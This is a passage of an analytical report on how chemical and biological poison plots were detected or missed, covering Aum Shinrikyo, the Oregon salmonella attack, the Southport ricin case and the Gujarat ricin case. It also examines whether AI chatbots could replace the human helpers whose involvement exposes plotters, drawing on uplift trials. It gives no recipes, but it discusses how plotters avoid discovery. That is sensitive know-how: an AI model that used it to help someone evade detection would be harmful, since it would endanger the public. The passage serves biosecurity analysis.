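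### What made them speak, or kept them silent

Self-protection is the easiest motive to document, because it tends to appear in the complaint. In December 2024, in a case similar to Colette Baker's and also in Minnesota, a Brooklyn Park woman called the police during an argument with her husband and gave them a drink that she believed he had poisoned. Like Baker, she didn't need to understand toxins to believe that she was in danger. CBS News' *Brooklyn Park man allegedly put ricin in wife's drink, prompting hazmat response* (2025) relies on a search warrant, so the account remains an allegation.

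Fear can also keep relatives quiet. Thomas Leahy, a Wisconsin man who made ricin, showed his stepson his stock of poisons in 1996. The boy and his mother described what they knew only after a police search had turned up suspicious materials. Leahy's sisters refused to let their addresses appear in police reports in case he came to kill them, and his mother at first refused to testify.

An associate who has helped with a plot has a different reason to stay silent, because calling the police could send them to prison. Michael Just's wife, Nora, was sentenced to three years for her part in his scheme to blackmail dairies, and the wife of the Cologne ricin maker was sentenced to eight. Both women were as well placed to know about their husbands' plots as Colette Baker was, but as far as published accounts show, neither told the police.

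People are more likely to report an associate after a quarrel, but the quarrel also makes the report harder to trust. The informant behind the mistaken anthrax case against Harris in 1998 had recently fallen out with Harris's companion. Colette Baker had a much graver grievance, and what she brought in was real. Police would have missed it if they had dismissed every report from an angry spouse or former partner.

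Conscience is the hardest motive to establish. The R.I.S.E. recruits and the Georgetown student are the most likely examples, but published accounts give few of their own words. For most of the American chemical cases that the National Academies reviewed, there is no detailed public account of how the threat was first identified or why the first person to report it did so.

Whatever the motive, a plotter's risk grows with the number of people who know. In an invented example, each of them has a 10 percent chance of reporting the plot, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one person reports it is:

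1 − (1 − 0.10)^(number of people who know)

This gives a 10 percent risk of being reported for a plotter with one confidant and about 65 percent for a plotter with ten. Crocker talked freely, so he ran this risk even though most of his listeners ignored him. But associates don't decide independently. Both R.I.S.E. recruits went to the police on the same day, and committed believers may all stay silent for the same reasons, so a plotter in a group of ten may be much safer than the formula implies. A plotter who confides only in a loyal relative, as Bergendorff seems to have done, may go undiscovered for years.

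## Why did some plots continue although others had seen the signs?

A warning helps only if the person who receives it understands it and can act on it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, eight months after neighbors complained of a strange smell around its compound. When the Rajneeshees made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984, health officials blamed restaurant workers. Axel Rudakubana, a teenager in northwest England, mentioned poison to police officers more than two years before a search of his home turned up ricin, and by the time of the search he had murdered three girls with a knife.

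Larry Wayne Harris's supplier and Douglas Baker's wife each reached an official who took them seriously. In these three cases, the witnesses either kept quiet or told people who did nothing decisive.

### Aum Shinrikyo's six years of warnings

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, and the Tokyo government recognized it as a religious corporation two years later. Its crimes began at about the same time. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) lists murder, attempted murder, kidnapping and burglary. The Diplomat's *Cult Shadow Still Looms Over Japan* (2011) cites a 1995 Senate estimate that the cult had up to 10,000 followers in Japan and another 65,000 abroad.

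| Date | What happened | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who opposed the cult, with his wife and baby son, and left an Aum badge in the home | Police in Kanagawa, who treated the case as a disappearance |
| February 1990 | One of the killers left the cult and anonymously sent a map showing where the child's body lay | Police, who searched and found nothing |
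| From 1992 | The cult built up a following in Russia and bought a Russian-made helicopter | Officials in Russia and Japan |
| 1993–1994 | Companies run by members bought chemicals and equipment | Suppliers |
| Summer 1993 | Members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building | Neighbors, who complained of the stench, and local officials |
| September 1993 | Asahara and a group of followers flew to Australia with dangerous chemicals in their luggage | Customs officers, and a court that fined two members |
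| June 27, 1994 | Members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto | Residents, doctors and police in Nagano |
| July 1994 | A strange smell spread near the cult's compound in Kamikuishiki | Neighbors and police in Yamanashi |
| Autumn 1994 | Tests found sarin residue in soil near the compound, and anonymous letters blamed Aum for Matsumoto | Police and journalists |
| January 1, 1995 | A national newspaper reported the residue | The public |
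| February 28, 1995 | Members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya in Tokyo | Tokyo police |
| March 20, 1995 | Members released sarin on the Tokyo subway | Thousands of passengers |

No outside scientist appears in the table because the cult had recruited its own, so it did not have to consult a stranger who might refuse and call the police. Masami Tsuchiya, who made its sarin, had a graduate degree in organic chemistry. Seiichi Endo had studied virology at Kyoto University, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists him as the cult's top biologist and head of its "Health and Welfare Ministry."

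The fullest study of these scientists is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* explains that his team interviewed key Aum members, including some on death row. Japan executed 13 members in 2018, so nobody can question them again.

Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). This fits the cult's record, since its biological attacks failed but its sarin killed people in two cities.

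Aum Shinrikyo had to buy materials, but its suppliers saw companies ordering chemicals that had industrial uses. The cult's foreign branches were more conspicuous. Fumihiro Joyu, who ran the Moscow office, bought time on Russian national radio and television, according to The Diplomat, but Russians saw a religious movement looking for converts.

In the summer of 1993, a complaint about the cult's anthrax attack reached officials but did not expose the attack. Residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, had reported a foul smell from the cult's building. Officials asked to inspect it, and the cult refused. They took a sample of fluid, but they were looking into a nuisance, and nobody had fallen ill in a way that suggested anything worse. Nobody tested the sample for anthrax until 1999. The bacteria turned out to belong to a harmless vaccine strain, like the material that led to Harris's second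 arrest.

### Why the Japanese police did not act sooner

After the Matsumoto attack, the police wrongly suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, who lived next to where the cult had released the gas and had called for help that night. Officers found chemicals at his house, searched it and questioned him for long periods, and newspapers all but named him as the culprit. Scientists identified the poison as sarin within a week, which should have weakened the case against a man with a few household and hobby chemicals. The police did not formally clear him until after the Tokyo attack. The sarin had put his wife in a coma, and she died in 2008. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE* lists seven deaths at Matsumoto, while later accounts list eight because they include hers.

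The information that pointed to Aum was divided among Japan's prefectural police forces, and each could regard what it had as inconclusive. Kanagawa's force had the Sakamoto case, Nagano's had the Matsumoto case, and Yamanashi's covered the compound. Officers in Kanagawa had known since 1989 that there was an Aum badge in the missing Sakamoto family's home. When people near the compound complained of a smell in July 1994, detectives in Nagano had no file on Aum and no reason to link the complaint to their own case.

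Anonymous letters blaming Aum for the Matsumoto sarin attack began to circulate among journalists in autumn 1994, according to FCCJ, the foreign correspondents' club in Tokyo. The writer seemed to know about chemistry and the cult's affairs, and may have been a former member. Nobody ever identified the writer, and an unsigned accusation is hard to use when applying for a search warrant. The writer had good reason not to sign, because the cult was killing dissidents and kidnapping members who tried to leave.

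The soil tests were much stronger evidence, and the police had them by November 1994. But no Japanese law prohibited a private person from making sarin. The residue near the compound suggested that someone had made or spilled sarin there, but did not prove who had released it in Matsumoto. Prosecutors in Ohio faced a similar gap in the law in the Harris case a few months later.

Aum's status as a religion made officials more cautious. The Japanese government had persecuted religious groups before 1945, and postwar law strongly protected them from official interference. The cult's lawyers accused its critics of persecution. Historians of the cult say police promptly looked into individual complaints but made no arrests. These historians blame divided jurisdiction, a lack of initiative and reluctance to investigate a religion. These causes are hard to separate because an officer reluctant to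 pursue a case could cite religious freedom as the reason for leaving it alone.

The police also feared that raiding a group that had sarin could kill their officers, because ordinary police had neither protective suits nor training in using them. Then, on January 17, 1995, an earthquake devastated Kobe and occupied the national authorities for weeks.

An ordinary crime finally ended the delay. Kariya, whose sister had fled the cult, disappeared from a Tokyo street in daylight on February 28, and a fingerprint on a rental document for the van used to abduct him led to an Aum member. The Tokyo police, the country's largest force, now had a kidnapping in their own territory. They borrowed protective equipment from the armed forces and planned large raids for March 22. Asahara learned that the raids were coming and ordered the subway attack to disrupt them. The attack killed 13 people and injured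 thousands.

Even weak pressure had reduced what the cult could do. After the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the residue on New Year's Day, members destroyed most of their sarin and disguised the plant as a place of worship. They made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry, and it was impure. Earlier raids would probably have prevented the attack. But news of the planned raids also prompted the attack, so a warning that reaches plotters before the police are ready can be dangerous.

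American agencies had also missed the cult. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Aum had been a clear danger to the Japanese government and to the security interests of the United States. Intelligence officials told the Senate that they had not been watching it. They had looked for chemical weapons in hostile states and known terrorist organizations, and Aum was neither.

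### The salad bars in Oregon

The Rajneeshees were followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru who moved to a ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, in 1981. They quarreled with the county over what they could build there, and their leaders decided to take control of its government in the November 1984 election, partly by making other residents too ill to vote. In September and October, members put salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, on salad bars in The Dalles, the largest town in the county, apparently as a trial run for election day.

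They got the bacteria easily because the commune ran its own medical clinic, and a commercial supplier sold the clinic a culture of a kind that medical laboratories routinely keep. Unlike Harris, the clinic was a genuine customer, so the supplier had no false identity to discover. Carus found that about a dozen people took part in the commune's biological plots and that no more than four worked on the bacteria in the laboratory.

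An earlier sign came on August 29, when two county commissioners became violently ill after visiting the ranch, where members had given them glasses of water. One of them went to the hospital. He suspected poisoning but had no proof, and a stomach illness has many possible innocent causes.

The outbreak in The Dalles affected ten restaurants and sent 45 people to the hospital, though nobody died. State health officials and the CDC interviewed patients and restaurant workers and traced what people had eaten. Many of the patients had used salad bars, but the investigators could not find a supplier, a water source or a single food that all the restaurants shared.

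The investigators concluded that infected workers had probably contaminated the food by failing to wash their hands. Many workers had been ill, some of them before the customers, and this kind of contamination causes outbreaks every year. Nobody had claimed responsibility or made a demand, and no witness had reported seeing anyone tamper with the food. Deliberate attacks with bacteria were almost unheard of, and the investigators knew of no earlier American outbreak caused by such tampering. Their theory did not explain why workers at ten restaurants would have spread the same strain within a few weeks, but outbreak investigations often leave details unexplained.

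Some local people suspected the commune from the start. In February 1985 James Weaver, an Oregon congressman, accused it in a speech to the House of Representatives, arguing that an accident didn't explain the pattern across the restaurants. He was right, but he had no direct evidence, and the commune's many enemies had already accused it of many other things. State health officials stood by their conclusion, and the commune called the speech bigotry.

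The group's leadership broke up in September 1985, when Ma Anand Sheela, Rajneesh's secretary and the effective ruler of the commune, left for Europe with several close associates. Rajneesh then accused them at a press conference of crimes including poisonings, and invited the authorities to investigate. Federal and state officers searched the clinic in early October and found a culture that matched the strain from the outbreak. Former insiders, including the mayor of the commune's town, cooperated with prosecutors. Sheela and Diane Onang, the nurse who had run the laboratory, pleaded guilty and served less than three years in prison.

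The truth emerged through associates, but only after they had fallen out. Rajneesh had his own reasons for accusing Sheela, who had humiliated him and whom he could now blame for everything. For a year before he accused her, about a dozen people had known the outbreak was deliberate, and none had told the authorities. Loyalty to the commune, dependence on it for a home and a livelihood, and guilt over what they had done may all have kept them quiet. R.I.S.E., the Chicago group, was exposed within weeks because two recruits became frightened.

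Laboratory evidence was of little use without a suspect. The health investigators had the outbreak strain from the beginning and could have compared it with the clinic's culture at any time, but they did not think anyone had caused the outbreak deliberately. Government scientists then waited twelve years, until 1997, to publish a full account, partly because they feared encouraging imitators. In the meantime, many doctors and health officials who might have learned from the case did not know its details.

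### What people knew before the Southport attack

On July 29, 2024, Rudakubana, then 17, attacked a children's dance class in Southport. He murdered Alice da Silva Aguiar, Bebe King and Elsie Dot Stancombe, and tried to murder ten other people. Police searched his home in a nearby village and found ricin under his bed. He had not used it, and the authorities had not known it was there.

The official Southport Inquiry (2026), led by the former judge Sir Adrian Fulford, reconstructed what others had known. Rudakubana ordered castor beans and laboratory equipment through Amazon in January 2022, when he was 15. British retailers must report suspicious sales of certain poisons and their ingredients, but this duty did not cover the ingredients of ricin. Each seller saw part of what he bought. Amazon had the whole list and the technology to search for worrying combinations, but it told the Inquiry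 it would need government guidance on which ones to look for.

Some of the parcels went to the next-door neighbor, who complained to Rudakubana's father. The father believed that one contained seeds. He had never seen his son garden, but he did not ask what the order was for, and he told the Inquiry that questioning his son led to violent outbursts. The neighbor had noticed only a misdirected delivery, and a bag of seeds would have looked innocent, unlike the forged documents in William Krar's misdelivered parcel.

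The best opportunity came on March 17, 2022, when Rudakubana's family reported him missing and two officers found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone, and he mentioned poison. Edrich (2025), in *Cops who stopped killer were unaware of THREE referrals*, reports that he spoke of wanting to make poison in the future, while the Inquiry refers in one place to earlier thoughts of using it. In both accounts he volunteered an interest in poisoning people, and he had bought castor beans two months earlier.

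Both officers were still in their probationary period. They knew little about his history and did not know that his school had referred him three times to Prevent, the government program for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. At 13 he had admitted taking a knife to school about ten times, and he had later returned to the school with a hockey stick and a knife and attacked a pupil. The officers treated the incident on the bus as a mental health episode and took him home.

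No agency then followed up his remark about poison. One of the officers sent a high-risk report to the county's child protection team, which closed the case after failing to reach his mother. The mental health service treating him never heard that he had talked about stabbing someone or about poison. A council worker who interviewed him five days later had little information about the incident, and he told her that he had not been carrying a weapon.

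The Inquiry concluded that if the officers had understood his history, they would have arrested him and very probably searched his home. Lancashire Constabulary (2025) accepts that officers had an opportunity to arrest him but finds it harder to say whether he would have been prosecuted. That caution is reasonable for the beans, which he could lawfully own. It is not clear when he made the ricin, and he was still ordering equipment at the end of April. But he had a knife on him and had already downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual, which he was later convicted of possessing. A search would at least have shown the police that his talk of poison was serious.

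His parents had another chance to report him a week before the murders. On July 22, 2024, his father persuaded a taxi driver not to take him to his old school, where the father feared he would carry out an attack. That day his parents cleaned his room and saw several alarming things, including a bow and arrows. His father poured away an unfamiliar liquid without suspecting that it might be poison. They told no one in authority. The Inquiry found that they wanted to keep their son out of care or prison, and that he would not have been free to commit the murders if they had reported what they knew.

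Fulford also judged it highly likely that proper arrangements among the agencies from 2019 would have prevented the attack. He is persuasive about this boy, whose record was exceptionally bad, but he worked backward from a murderer and did not count the other violent teenagers with long files who never kill anyone. His findings are stronger evidence that the agencies mishandled the information they had than that they could have identified the boy as a future mass murderer.

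### Why the warnings failed

Ordinary-looking purchases played a part in all three cases, but they looked ordinary for different reasons. Aum's companies bought chemicals that factories use, the Rajneeshees' clinic bought a culture that clinics keep, and Rudakubana bought seeds that gardeners plant. A more attentive supplier might have asked Aum's companies what they were manufacturing, but it is hard to see what the clinic's supplier should have asked.

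The separation of information did the most damage in Japan and Southport. An invented example shows why. Suppose one person in 100,000 is planning a poison attack, and three different clues are each 50 times as common among such people as among everyone else. If the clues are independent, the odds that a person is a plotter are:

(1 ÷ 99,999) × 50^(number of clues)

| Clues that one agency holds | Chance that the person is a plotter |
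|---|---|
| One | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Two | About 1 in 41 |
| Three | About 5 in 9 |

Three agencies with one clue each could all reasonably close their files, even though a single agency with all three clues would more likely than not be right to suspect a plot. Real clues overlap, so combining them adds less than the formula implies. For example, a boy expelled from school for carrying a knife is also more likely to be referred to Prevent.

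Separation was also only part of the problem in Southport. Fulford found that by December 2019 the agencies had enough information to see that Rudakubana was dangerous. They passed him from one to another because none accepted responsibility for the risk he posed. Prevent dealt with terrorism, and he had no clear ideology. Social services concentrated on dangers to the child. A shared database would not have helped much if each agency still thought another was in charge.

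Legal caution held officials back in different ways. Japanese police had no crime to charge and wanted to avoid offending a religion. In England, Rudakubana's new school asked the council about his history in May 2022, and the council replied that it could share this only with a parent's consent or if there was an immediate safeguarding risk. Such rules protect many harmless people. They caused trouble here partly because officials treated them as a reason to stop instead of looking for a lawful alternative, such as arresting Rudakubana for carrying a knife. Lancashire Constabulary suggested that policing may have gone too far in seeing children as victims who need protection from the harms of detention.

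Some of the people who knew most stayed silent because they were afraid. Defectors from Aum risked kidnapping or death, and the village of Namino, in southern Japan, agreed to pay the cult a large sum to leave. Rudakubana frightened his parents, and in May 2022 his father turned away a visiting teacher because he thought his son might attack him. By July 2024, saying nothing had become more dangerous than speaking up, so fear explains the parents' silence less well then than in 2022.

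The Oregon investigators were the most clearly misled by the novelty of the weapon. They had plenty of information and were willing to investigate, but they did not seriously consider that someone had caused the outbreak on purpose. In Matsumoto, the police knew within a week that the poison was a nerve agent but still looked for a culprit among the neighbors. After the subway attack, expectations swung the other way. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty terrorist attack with such weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, little of this had happened. Officials who suspect an attack in every case will waste their attention on false alarms, so the better lesson from Oregon is to consider a deliberate cause until the evidence rules it out.

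### What has been fixed

Governments have dealt with some of these failures, most thoroughly where a specific law was missing.

| Failure | What has changed | What is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking purchases | An international treaty in force since 1997 requires governments to monitor the main ingredients of chemical weapons | Britain has not settled on new controls for castor beans |
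| Information in separate agencies | Since 1996, Japanese police forces have had wider powers to work outside their own prefectures; Britain has strengthened guidance on what schools pass on about pupils | Britain has not yet chosen one agency to manage violent young people |
| Legal caution | Japan banned the making and possession of sarin in April 1995 and allowed official surveillance of groups like Aum in 1999 | Officials still have to judge when a warning justifies a search |
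| Fear | Little, since no change in the law makes a violent relative or group less frightening | How to protect people who report |
| An unexpected weapon | American health officials and the FBI train to investigate suspicious outbreaks together, and laboratories compare strains nationally | An attack that resembles a natural outbreak can still mislead investigators at first |

Britain's reforms are the most recent and the least complete. In July 2026 the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) accepted every recommendation addressed to central government. The department had finished its review of castor bean sales in May, and ministers asked officials to develop and test the options further. Fulford wants them to consider a limit on how many beans a customer can buy at once. This would restrict what a single order could supply, but it would not help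 sellers identify worrying customers.

Looking for suspicious combinations of purchases is more directly relevant to detection. Fulford left that idea to the second phase of his Inquiry, which began on July 8, 2026, according to Landmark Chambers' *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins* (2026), and is due to report in spring 2027. A system that looked for these combinations could connect orders that no single seller would see together. It would also flag gardeners, teachers and hobby chemists, so the police would get a large number of false alarms, as they would if seed sellers reported every evasive customer.

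The government has also changed how Prevent handles repeated referrals and has introduced a bill that would make it a crime to plan a mass-casualty attack even without a terrorist motive. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) adds that new guidance explains when to refer dangerous people who lack a clear ideology, and that a taskforce is working on a new approach to people fascinated by violence. These measures address cases like Rudakubana's. They would have made less difference on the bus, where two inexperienced officers needed to know his history that evening and ask what he had meant by poison.

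## Which exposure points could AI assistance remove?

AI assistance is most likely to remove one exposure point, the request for technical advice. A plotter who gets a good answer from an AI model does not have to ask a chemist, an author or a militant abroad. But few of the published discoveries depended on such a request, and plotters often wanted something else from the person they asked, such as poison, weapons or orders. In November 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor over an alleged ricin plot. By one account, he had consulted ChatGPT as part of the plot. He also had a handler abroad, and the police stopped him just after he had picked up a bag of pistols.

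### The substitution argument

The argument that AI will make plots harder to discover has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Plotters lack the knowledge they need.
2. Asking other people for it exposes them.
3. AI can supply enough of it.
4. Therefore, a plotter who uses AI has to let fewer people know.

Most plotters lack knowledge. Binder found that the great majority of ideological perpetrators had little technical ability, and in Carus's survey people without training seldom obtained a biological agent. *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*, a commentary from the New Delhi defense institute MP-IDSA, counts more than 40 ricin plots or incidents since 1978, none of which caused mass casualties.

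But plotters who lacked knowledge did not always ask someone for help. The Cologne ricin maker and the Norwegian teenager apparently learned from online material, so for simple poisons the internet had replaced some human advisers before chatbots existed. Web pages cannot answer follow-up questions, however. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) points out that a chatbot can, and that it keeps track of the conversation from one session to the next. If AI removes an exposure point that the internet left in place, it is probably the request for help from someone who has read the instructions and is stuck.

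There is less evidence that asking people for help exposes plotters. John Minnery, who wrote manuals on killing, reported William Chanslor, but there is no published case of a legitimate scientist reporting a request for help with a weapon. Surveillance of militants' conversations offers more support, since it seems to have exposed the Castrop-Rauxel plot.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only when the plotter wanted only knowledge from the other person. A chatbot's answer cannot replace the access of a doctor who steals a toxin from his laboratory, or the orders and approval of a militant commander.

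### Can AI replace a human expert?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest laboratory test of the third premise, a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025 made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resembled demanding virology work.

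In the AI group, 5.2 percent of participants (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet group. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how AI models refuse dangerous requests, notes that the many failures in both groups reduced the trial's statistical power. The trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Active Site, which ran the trial, also reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. This suggests some benefit, but the 16 results are not independent evidence, because someone who manages one step is more likely to manage the next.

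Results on computer-based tasks look very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. A researcher on the Cambridge trial, writing for the AI testing organization METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices using models of that generation mostly failed at the laboratory work.

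Bad advice is another explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. A better model could do little about novices' clumsiness, but it could give them fewer wrong instructions, so the 2025 result no longer settles what a novice could do with a late-2026 model. Only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more finished work.

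Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Their informed opinion deserves weight, but it doesn't measure how often a beginner would succeed.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, takes a middle position. It concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, but it also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through a difficult virology procedure. That claim would have been doubtful for the models in the Cambridge trial.

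AI developers' own pre-release tests are more recent but less conclusive. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for a biological weapon. Some used an early version of the company's Beam model and others used Kimi K3, a rival model, without knowing which they had. Assessors scored the plans against 14 criteria. Nobody did laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the trial could help Reflection judge how much danger Beam would add to what was already available, but it could not measure how much AI adds to a plotter's ability.

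OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 also describes a test that involved no novice. In the passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself on harmless organisms. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do design work that once needed a specialist, and that automated laboratories might one day do the physical work as well. A plotter would still need access to such a laboratory, and its operators would be new potential witnesses.

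*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares several of these studies and some earlier ones.

| Published | Participants | Models | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Unnamed | Exercise in which teams played attackers | No significant benefit from AI |
| 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3 | Controlled trial | No significant benefit |
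| 2025 | 8 people | A Claude model | Laboratory | No evidence of benefit |
| 2025 | 10 people | Unnamed | Laboratory | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and others | Computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models | Laboratory | No significant benefit |

All the models named in the table are at least a year old. None of the trials in it gave one group of novices a chatbot and another group a willing specialist, which is the comparison needed to find out whether AI can replace an expert. They mostly compared AI with the internet. A novice might gain a lot from AI and still learn much less than a microbiologist at the next bench could have taught him.

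The laboratory studies also concern living organisms, whereas most of the plots that police have discovered involved toxins or chemicals. A poison may require less skill than a virus, so AI's advice might be sufficient sooner. But plotters could already find written advice on the most common poisons without AI, so AI could add less.

### The Gujarat ricin case

On the evening of November 7, 2025, officers from the Anti-Terrorism Squad of the Indian state of Gujarat stopped a car near a toll plaza outside Ahmedabad. Shah (2025) writes in *The Bioterror Conspiracy* that they had a precise tip-off, had watched the car for some hours and believed they were intercepting gunrunners. They found Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a doctor from Hyderabad who had studied medicine in China, with three pistols, 30 cartridges and a container of castor oil.

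The castor oil seems to have shifted the officers' attention from guns to ricin. Gujarat is a major producer of castor, and the police wanted to know why anyone would bring the oil there from Hyderabad, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* (2025). The answers were inconsistent, so the police investigated further. A search of Saiyed's home then found what investigators describe as a small laboratory.

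Police later traced two other suspects, a tailor named Azad Suleman Sheikh and a student named Mohammad Suhail Khan, through information on Saiyed's phone, according to the police briefing reported in The Pioneer's *Gujarat ATS unravels Ricin poison terror plot* (2025). Gujarat Samachar places the two in the car with him, but the briefing is probably more reliable. Police allege that the pair collected the pistols near the Pakistani border, where a drone had delivered them, and passed them to Saiyed. They also allegedly scouted locations in three cities. An ATS official told ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* that the doctor and the other two had not known each other, and that the bag of weapons was their only link.

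Saiyed's alleged handler was Abu Khadija, a member of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region. The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor’s ricin terror plot* reports that Khadija sent him instructions for making ricin through Telegram, and Gujarat Samachar reports that police recovered such instructions from the suspects' phones. Accounts differ on how far Saiyed got. MP-IDSA's commentary says he was manufacturing large quantities, but the official who spoke to ThePrint said that Saiyed had started making ricin but had not finished, and that investigators did not know how he meant to use it.

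India's National Investigation Agency (NIA), the federal counterterrorism force, took over the case in January 2026 and announced charges against all three men on May 5. According to Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026), the agency alleges that they planned a mass poisoning in public places and that the handler had promised to make Saiyed Islamic State's leader for South Asia. It accuses Sheikh and Khan of handling money and weapons, keeping in touch with handlers and scouting targets. The prosecution has to prove these allegations in court. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA Charges Three in ISIS Bioterror Plot* reports that investigators were still tracing the handlers.

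The police have not disclosed who gave them the tip-off. ORF's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot*, from another Indian research institute, refers to intelligence about Saiyed, while Shah's account suggests that the authorities learned of the guns first. ATS sources told ThePrint that he had been involved with Islamic State's regional branch on social media for two years. The tip-off could have come from an agency watching the branch's contacts, which could have learned of both Saiyed and the delivery, or from an informant along the weapons route. None of these accounts credits a seller of castor products, a scientist or an AI company with the tip-off.

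MP-IDSA's commentary says that police detected the plot at the procurement or processing stage, and recommends monitoring purchases of castor beans. This describes how far the plot had gone and does not mean that a purchase exposed it. On present evidence, Saiyed's dealings with militants exposed him, and police found the ricin while looking for guns.

### Where the chatbot claim came from

*Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* reports that Saiyed used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them, and that investigators found this in his search history. The company Indago Technologies produced the document, and WaterISAC, a security information center for American water utilities, hosts it on its website.

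Indago's software generated the assessment from Indian press reports, and according to a note at the end, nobody edited the text afterward. Readers have reason to check critical details, as the document advises, because it says that Saiyed lived alone in his apartment but also that relatives noticed he locked himself in his room.

The sentence about ChatGPT cites four news articles. The Federal's article does not mention a chatbot and attributes the instructions to the handler. The claim may come from one of the other three, in The Times of India, OpIndia and the Financial Express. If so, the original source was probably an unnamed investigator who spoke to a reporter in the week after the arrest.

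Alexe repeated the claim in August 2026 and called the case an early example of a plotter seeking knowledge from AI. Her source was the Indago assessment, so her article is not independent confirmation.

The NIA's announcement of the charges, as Rediff and News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) report it, does not mention a chatbot. In its charges over the car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort, also in November 2025, the agency did accuse one man of using ChatGPT to research explosives, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). The omission in Saiyed's case is therefore evidence against the claim that he used ChatGPT, but only weak evidence, because a press statement leaves out most of what is in the charges. His use of ChatGPT is best treated as reported but unconfirmed.

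If the claim about ChatGPT is true, the chatbot still did not make the handler, Khadija, unnecessary. Khadija allegedly gave Saiyed technical instructions as well, and also offered him pistols and a title. Even if ChatGPT had answered his questions perfectly, it would have replaced only the instructions, and Saiyed would still have driven to Gujarat for the guns. A plotter could have used AI to avoid contact with Islamic State only if he wanted nothing from it but advice.

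According to MP-IDSA's commentary, the plot was part of a strategy of using skilled people. If so, Saiyed was himself the accomplice recruited for skill. A handler with access to a capable AI model might settle for a recruit without a medical degree. That would give him many more people to choose from, but he would still have to contact them, and any of them could be an informant or under surveillance.

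### Would AI have replaced the helpers in earlier plots?

Castrop-Rauxel is the clearest case in which AI assistance could have removed an exposure point. The FBI reportedly learned of that plot from an online chat. If the Iranian suspect had put his questions to an AI model instead, there might have been no such conversation to read, though some AI providers might have noticed the questions. But if he had joined the chat partly for encouragement or companionship, he might have kept talking to people there, and risked the same exposure, whatever an AI model told him.

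AI would probably have changed little in the Sydney case. A chatbot might have supplied some of the Khayat brothers' technical instructions, but the foreign warning was about the plan to bomb an aircraft. The brothers could have avoided that warning only with a different plot, one that Islamic State did not direct.

Chanslor's case falls in between, because he wanted poison from Minnery as well as advice. With a chatbot to advise him, he might never have telephoned Minnery, who reported him, but he would still have needed to obtain or make the poison. He had already advertised in magazines for an expert, so he might have approached another stranger.

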